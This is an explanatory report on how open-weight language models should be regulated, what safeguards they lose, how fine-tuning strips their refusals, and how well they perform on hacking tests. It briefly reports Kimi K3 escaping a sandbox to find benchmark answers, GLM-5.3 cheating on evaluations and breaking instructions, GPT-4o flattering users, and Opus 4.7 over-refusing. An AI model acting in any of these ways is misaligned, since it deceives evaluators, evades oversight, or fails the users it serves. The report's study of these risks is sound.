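# Open-weight language models: regulation by compute threshold or by market competition

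## What is an open-weight release, and what is the dispute about?

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download them, run the model and change it. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and other people can use it only through the developer's service. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and researchers have argued over whether the law should treat published weights differently. Some want legal duties to apply once the computing power used to train a model passes a set threshold. Others think competition is enough to discipline developers. Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek, so the dispute is now about trade as well as safety.

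### What a downloader can do

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, and gives a probability for each word or fragment that might come next. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. The trained weights are stored in files that anyone who has them can copy.

Customers of a closed model never hold its weights. Businesses usually reach such a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer can log each request, refuse some of them, close an account, and change or retire the model. Someone with the weights can run the model unmonitored, keep the same version for years, retrain it, share it, and undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Nobody can recall the weights once they are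 released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but copies on private machines remain.

Most uses of open-weight models are ordinary. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen to suit its own standards and runs it entirely inside its own infrastructure, and that the maker of the coding tool Cursor built a model on a version of Kimi. Closed developers also sell some customisation. OpenAI, for example, has let customers retrain GPT-5 through its API, but this happens on OpenAI's machines and under its terms.

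Downloading a model is of little use without a computer that can run it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware and others fit on a personal device. Many companies rent the machines. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved service providers in the United States. Customers can therefore use open-weight models through an API, as they can closed models, but the host need not be the developer, and a customer who dislikes one host can look for another.

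### Why "open-weight" and "open-source" differ

Open-source software comes with the code programmers need to understand and rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the usual definition of the term and has extended it to AI. *The Open Source AI Definition* requires open-source weights to come with the code that produced them and information about the training data. Most developers who publish weights leave those out.

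In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) agreed on four labels, which bind nobody:

| G7 label | What the developer releases free of charge |
|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, the code for running and training the model, and all training data, under an open-source licence |
| Open Source AI | The same, except that a detailed description may replace data that the developer cannot legally or technically share |
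| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code for running the model, under an open-source licence |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code for running the model, under a licence that restricts use |

Everyday usage is looser. Meta's Llama models carry restrictive licences, so the G7's last label fits them best, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Llama 4 as open-weight, and most people in the debate call it that too. The looser usage matters little for questions of misuse, because a licence does not stop someone willing to ignore it.

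Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that even a ladder like this one is too simple. They split an AI system into eight components, from computing hardware and data to the people who build it, and criticize officials for looking at little besides the weights. Their description of the industry is persuasive, but the weights still deserve most of the attention in the dispute over releases, because anyone who has them and a little code can run and alter the model. Someone with only the data and training code must still pay for the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

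### Terms that recur

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a criminal might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing harmful requests.

*Distillation* is training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the "teacher"). The student learns to imitate the teacher without repeating its costly training. Because distillation requires only outputs, a company can distil a closed model without access to its weights.

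*Safeguards* are measures against misuse. Some are part of the model's weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters, monitoring and account bans.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. It measures total operations, not operations per second. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations.

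### The range of policies

Governments have more than two choices. In rising order of strictness, the main ones are these:

| Policy | What it demands | What follows for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules | Obedience to general law, such as the law on fraud or copyright | The developer publishes when it likes |
| Disclosure duties | Published facts about the model, its tests or its users | Release goes ahead, and outsiders can judge it better |
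| Mandatory testing | Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Release waits for the results, and a bad result may block it |
| Licensing | Permission from a public body, usually with conditions | Release is hard to square with any condition that needs lasting control |
| Ban | No publication, or no use | Lawful release or lawful use ends within the country |

Some people would go further than "no special rules" and exempt open-weight models from duties that apply to closed models. A ban could apply to developers who publish weights or to the companies that use them. The ban that Washington discussed in 2026 would have applied to American companies that use Chinese models.

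Several proposals fall in the middle of the table. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, proposes better model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with a model) and licence terms written for models instead of software. In November 2026 the Trump administration was weighing a disclosure duty for users, under which a company such as Airbnb would have to announce on its website that it runs a Chinese model. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argues for the same mandatory safety tests for Chinese models as for any other. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes a tiered scheme that lets developers open a model further as they produce better evidence of safety. Licensing is another option, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating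 AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution but wants any licensing regime to include free-speech protections.

Liability can be combined with any of these policies because it applies after harm has occurred. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors of open-weight models legally liable for harms they could have foreseen.

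A compute threshold does not appear in the table because it determines which models a duty applies to, not what the duty is. A legislature could attach the same threshold to a mild disclosure duty or to a licence. People who set "thresholds" against "competition" usually mean the two ends of the range. At one end, the state fixes duties in advance for every model above the threshold, which can include a duty to ask permission. At the other, the state adds nothing to general law, and how careful a developer has to be depends on its customers, rivals and reputation.

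Few prominent parties hold either position in its pure form. The companies that signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter posted by Microsoft, oppose early restrictions on open models but acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Anthropic, the most prominent company that did not sign, wants compulsory testing, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

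### Three questions that get mixed up

People often argue about one of these matters with evidence that belongs to another.

Whether open weights are dangerous is a question of fact. OECD's *AI openness* recommends assessing a release's *marginal risk*, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by closed models and tools such as search engines. Marginal risk can differ from one model to the next.

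Regulators can choose which models a rule covers by training compute, tested capability, or the developer's size or home country. Someone who is certain that a few open models are dangerous may still think training compute is a poor way to identify them.

People also disagree about who should set the standard, which could be a regulator, an industry body, the developers themselves, or buyers through their purchases. One concern is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep rivals out. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accuses the leading closed labs of wanting the government to remove their open competitors. Even if he is right about their motive, a given model may still help people break into computer networks, and a test showing that it does would not make the closed labs fit to write the rule.

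### From licensing proposals to Kimi K3

The first proposals were for licensing. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing body in a framework for legislation, but Congress did not enact it.

The next dispute was in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill tied safety duties to training compute and cost, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. As Nobel and colleagues read the bill, open-weight frontier models could not have met its duties on monitoring and conduct after release, because a developer cannot patch or police copies on other people's machines. On that reading, the bill would have prevented the most capable open releases without explicitly banning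 them, which is why open-weight developers cared so much about a bill that also applied to closed models.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o1 on several benchmarks. Its release weakened the earlier proposals' assumption that a rule on American developers would cover most of the models worth worrying about.

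Officials in Washington looked for ways that year to keep Chinese models out. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have required a licence for American access. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues blocked these plans because they feared harm to innovation.

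Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the dispute in July 2026. It was cheap and nearly as good as the leading American models, and American companies were adopting models like it. Some officials worried about hidden backdoors. Others accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the White House considers ordinary distillation legitimate but covert distillation on an industrial scale theft. On 23 July the British and American government testing institutes published a joint evaluation that put K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. The evaluation covers only one kind of danger, but it suggests that copying and market share drove the alarm at least as much as any measured threat from K3. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reported that 21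 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, signed a statement the same day in favour of open-source AI with "strong security assurance".

In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which companies may submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework's text rules out interpreting it to restrict open models after release. By late November officials had still not banned or otherwise restricted Chinese models, or punished their makers.

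### Who stands where

More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the industry letter by early August, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Google and OpenAI, whose main products are closed. OpenAI's position is unclear. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had recently described both companies warning policymakers about powerful open weights, and OpenAI wants a national framework but has not explained how it would work. Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), but it opposes a ban. The White House defends open weights in general and threatens sanctions over distillation, while two Republican committee chairs in the House, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are investigating American companies that use Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden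 White House, fears losing models that scientists can take apart. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open weights at home would cede the lead in open models to other countries, and Hedlin wants the United States to build safer open models of its own. In China, Xi Jinping called for openness as well as security and control in a July speech. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concludes that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

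## Which safeguards are lost when weights are published, and which can survive?

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, close accounts, correct faults and, as a last resort, withdraw it. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute considers the others "largely infeasible" once weights are public.

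### What happens to each safeguard

*Trained refusals* are stored in the weights, so they still apply to casual users after release, but anyone willing to retrain the model can remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable safeguards. Someone who wants an unrestricted model may only need to download one of these altered copies. Some models have few effective refusals to remove. When the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

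*Input and output filters* are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. A developer can publish them alongside the weights, and a careful company will probably use them, but someone with bad intentions can leave them out.

*Monitoring* lets the developer of a closed model look for suspicious patterns across many requests and ask customers to prove who they are. Nobody can do this for every user of an open model. A company that hosts one can keep logs and run filters, but only for its own customers. Statistical tests can help show whether one model descends from another, and developers can build some kinds of watermark into the weights. These partial substitutes help trace where a model has spread, but they do not reveal what a private user asks it.

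*Account bans* have no counterpart, because a downloader needs no account.

*Later patches* become optional, because the old version of an open model keeps working after the developer publishes a corrected one. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that is an open-weight model, downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face.

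*Withdrawal* makes a model harder to find and leaves existing copies untouched.

Publishing weights does add one kind of protection. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that open weights allow widespread red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. Outsiders can test a closed model this way only as much as its developer permits.

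### Why further training undoes refusals

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Developers teach refusals afterwards by fine-tuning the model on much less data. This changes how the model responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Further fine-tuning can change the responses again, and the developer cannot prevent it, because whoever holds the weights can change any number in them.

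Several studies have found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens safeguards, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken them by accident.

### Release cannot be undone

A developer who wrongly withholds a model can still publish it later, but one who wrongly publishes it cannot take it back. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that this makes everything done before release more important for open models. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who warns that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

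Some faults are discovered only after release. Kimi K3's weights were published on 27 July 2026, according to Forkast. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to look up a benchmark's answers online. The developer of a closed model could have restricted access while it investigated, but Moonshot, having published the weights, could change only its own service and its next model.

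A published model can also become more capable than it was when its developer tested it, as other people write better software around it and collect better data for fine-tuning. But it matters less as stronger models appear. Being unable to recall a model is therefore most serious for the release that first makes a dangerous ability freely available, and much less serious when several similar models are already in circulation.

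### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Because anyone can retrain an open model, a test of the published version alone may understate the danger. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how harmful an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They retrained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, and also trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

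Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. Making it more dangerous was harder:

- **Biology.** The retrained model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on every internal test but one, which it won by a single point. On four outside tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average. It was generally level with or slightly ahead of the best open models of the time.
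- **Hacking.** The extra training made no clear difference, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 overall. No model, o3 included, completed any of the attacks on simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's internal rules rate a model's biological ability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group also judged the retrained gpt-oss to be below High, in both biology and hacking.

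The researchers did not retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they used small training sets and simple software tools, so a real attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than they did.

The hacking result is the one I would least expect to hold for newer models.

Wallace and colleagues traced most of the failures to weak general skills, such as time management and tool use, and models have since improved at these. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in the test by CAISI and its British counterpart.

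Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by its marginal risk. A series of open models, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. Their method is still the most realistic way to test an open model before publication, but Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test.

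### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Retraining restores a suppressed ability fairly easily. Teaching a model something it never learned should take more work, and *Deep Ignorance* tested whether it does. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on unfiltered text, and others on text with material related to biological weapons removed.

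The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and passed documents with two or more to a small language model, which classified whether the content was a concern. The filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search caught, 8 to 9% of the total.

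The researchers tested the models with a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. In the harder format, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of biology, over 10,000 updates to the weights. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

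That is a large improvement, but from a low base. The whole 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so an attacker could run more steps. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The question set and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and material on real weapons would require rarer expertise. If they are right, filtering is a serious obstacle for amateurs but only a minor one for states.

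A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, they answered well. A model connected to a search engine might find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the information gains little from the model. This is a fair point about single facts, but it is less convincing for work that combines many sources, and researchers have yet to compare filtered and unfiltered models with search tools on complex tasks. The experiment also used small models that were not trained as chatbots, and it tested knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project.

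OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biology from its pretraining data and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. But Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. A model can still learn a lot from a dataset at half weight, which may explain why the result differs from *Deep Ignorance*, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to be sure.

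### What Kimi K3.1 Pro shows about data removal

In October 2026 Moonshot applied the idea to a leading open model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that AI will make hacking easier. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and also trained a version without the cuts for comparison. Constantin gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

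| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3 did.

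One reason is that the cuts came too late to remove anything K3 had already learned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training (training after pretraining). Another reason is probably that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing it, and Moonshot was training the model to be a better programmer. A biology filter can discard documents on a few specialised topics, but a filter that removed everything useful to a hacker would also remove much of what makes a model good at coding. Casper and colleagues list such entwined abilities among the field's unsolved problems.

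K3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence against filtering in general, since Moonshot did not do what O'Brien and colleagues did. It is better evidence that late cuts do little to reduce hacking ability. The scores also apply only to the model as released. Someone who fine-tuned it on the missing material might recover much of the lost ability, and the 90.5% gives a rough idea of how much. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own count it succeeded, because DeepSeek's model already scored higher.

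### Training a model to resist tampering

Other methods modify a finished model and are meant to make its dangerous knowledge hard to recover. *Deep Ignorance* tested a leading one, circuit breaking, alongside filtering. Circuit breaking trains the model so that harmful material produces scrambled activity inside the network, while activity on ordinary material stays the same.

Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. It then failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. The same training did not affect the filtered models' biology scores.

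Circuit breaking helped where filtering was weak. Models with both protections resisted answering dangerous questions even when given the answer. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Results from the inventors of such methods call for some caution. Casper and colleagues note that inventors often report resistance to thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning or more, while independent attackers usually defeat the safeguards within several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. An attacker with enough data and training can undo any safeguard in the weights, so the realistic goal is to increase how much of both the attacker needs.

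### Keeping risky knowledge in separate modules

Filtering removes knowledge that is also useful to vaccine researchers and security engineers, so a developer who wants to serve them as well has to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this, developed at the company AE Studio with Anthropic. The method adds a small module to the network for each risky subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the updates go mainly to the virology module and less often to the rest of the network. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

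In the main experiment, the researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text and four specialised subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code). Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as never having trained on that subject. One training run produced five versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the removed subjects, the modular and filtered models both resisted relearning them well, but a model treated with an "unlearning" method after training recovered almost all of its lost ability.

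The experiments covered seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removal was measured by how much of a normal training run an ordinary model would need to predict virology text as well as the model did after removal. On this measure, removal worked better in larger models, although they still predicted virology text better than the smaller ones did. Modules also did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels, which matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

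Roland and colleagues designed the method for closed models, whose developer can switch modules on for trusted customers. To adapt it to open weights, a developer could delete the risky modules before publishing the model and offer the full version only as a service. The modules would have to be deleted rather than just switched off, because a downloader could switch them back on.

The method is not yet ready for practical use. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 600 times as many as the largest model in the experiments. The researchers measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help with an attack. They have not yet worked out how to turn a modular model into a chatbot. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and is unsure whether it ever will.

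### Releasing in stages

A developer can also delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible. It might first give access to a small group of testers, then sell the model as a service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. It could even let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines, to see what people do with altered versions while it can still stop them.

Casper and colleagues discuss several technical ways to extend the middle stage. A developer could publish most of the model and keep some of its layers on a server, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Encryption could let people hold a model they cannot run without the developer's help, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. A third option ties the model to secure hardware, which many users would not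 have. None of these is an open-weight release, because users cannot run the whole model independently, and none protects the weights after full publication.

Staged release works only if the developer is prepared to stop before publishing the weights. When Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October 2026, it planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which left at most 12 days to discover a problem. Moonshot had released K3's weights only four days after the British and American institutes published their preliminary findings on that model.

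## How much extra misuse do open weights cause?

Losing safeguards matters only to the extent that it leads people to do more harm. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) called this extra harm the marginal risk and proposed a way to estimate it.

### Six steps to an estimate

Their method takes one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Describe the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
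2. Estimate how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Phishing shows why the fourth step, finding evidence of marginal risk, is hard. An open model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but people were writing them long before, and spam filters can catch them whoever the author is. The evidence would have to show that more emails get through or that more victims pay, which a sample of well-written emails does not do.

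Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. The studies of phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence for the fourth step. Their warnings may still be right, but the gaps partly explain the bad temper in the debate, because people were basing their arguments on different parts of the problem.

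The group then applied the method to two cases. They rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. The low rating, from February 2024, assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. People now dispute both assumptions.

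### A baseline that keeps rising

An estimate of marginal risk depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that raises the yearly damage from some crime by 5% over the level after the previous release. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet damage after the tenth release is 63% higher than before the first. OpenAI's researchers raised this worry when they tested gpt-oss. Closed models with weak safeguards also distort the comparison. If anyone can trick a closed model into helping with an attack, an equally capable open model seems harmless by comparison, even though it can help with the same attack.

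Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the status quo, and the right one depends on who is making the decision. A developer deciding whether to publish can reasonably consider the effect of its own release, since its rivals' models would still be available if it held back. A legislature writes one rule for all ten developers, so it should compare a world with the whole series to one without it.

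### What open models can do in hacking tests

Testers have measured hacking more than any other kind of misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) first comparison of open and closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight require a specialist with at least ten years of experience.

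GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The test also cannot distinguish a model that lacks hacking skill from one that stalls because it loses track of a long task.

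Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. For each flaw, a model tries to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards, so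 the scores reflect ability and overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the closed models.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. This is a guess, since nobody outside Moonshot knows what data K3 was trained on. If it is right, a closed developer's filters slow the spread of hacking ability to other models, as well as limiting misuse of its own.

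They would not slow a developer that trains the skill directly, as Z.ai did with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model practised finding flaws in controlled environments, and that in August Z.ai thought it so capable that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 solved 84.5% of CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench.

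High scores need some checking, though, because a model that finds the answer by cheating has not shown that it could do the task. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but also break its instructions in separate evaluations.

### How far behind are open models?

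Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI calls it preparation time, because network defenders can use the best closed models before anyone can run a similarly capable model without safeguards. The two institutes and the research group Epoch AI publish estimates of the lag, and Epoch AI collects its own in *Open-weight models*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with dated American ones, and The Decoder has reported an estimate by Lyptus Research based on 291 hacking tasks.

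| Tester | Ability tested | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Several, to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading open models | about 3 months |
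| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading open models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

All the 2026 figures put the gap between four and seven months, with no clear trend. AISI found the gap in hacking narrowing, but Epoch's later figure is at the top of AISI's range, and the two groups use different tests. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest that open models are further behind in general ability than in hacking, while Epoch's estimates suggest the opposite.

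AISI warns against projecting its result forward, because two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026. The open models it tested had caught up only with closed models from before those jumps.

Even if open models trail closed ones by only a few months, the difference in ability can be large. Lyptus measured the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, in the time a human would need, and found that it had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models also trailed closed ones by 5.7 months, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

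The open models are cheaper to run, however. AISI estimates that, at the developers' list prices, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. AISI gave each model the same limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the open models than the test allowed. More attempts help if a model fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. For example, if K3's true success rate on the network attack is one in ten, ten attempts give it about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

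The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones, because they had no staff defending them and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help once someone gives it initial access.

### From a simulation to a real browser

In October 2026, Epoch's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested, under more realistic conditions, whether GLM-5.3 could produce such exploits unaided. When an open-source project repairs a security flaw, the repaired code often becomes public before the update reaches users. In the meantime, an attacker who reads the repair can work out the flaw and exploit it. This used to take time and expertise, or special access to a leading closed model.

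The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out, and it had up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

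GLM-5.3 did more than read the repair. In one attempt it gained the ability to change the browser's memory, found that other protections still blocked the attack, and kept diagnosing crashes and adding stages until the attack worked. Against the most recent versions, it also used a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla repaired it on 27 October.

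This is the best evidence so far that an open model has removed a real obstacle for attackers, but the $1,000 figure leaves out most of what the team spent. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including building a realistic test environment. The team spent about as much on Chrome and failed to break in. A working exploit is also just one stage of a crime, and Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the attacker must still bring people to the page.

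### What the models do without refusing

A capable model adds less risk if it reliably refuses harmful requests. Test results seem to conflict on whether GLM-5.2 does. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* summarises a test by the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. But GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that CAISI gave it, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak (wording designed to trick a model into complying).

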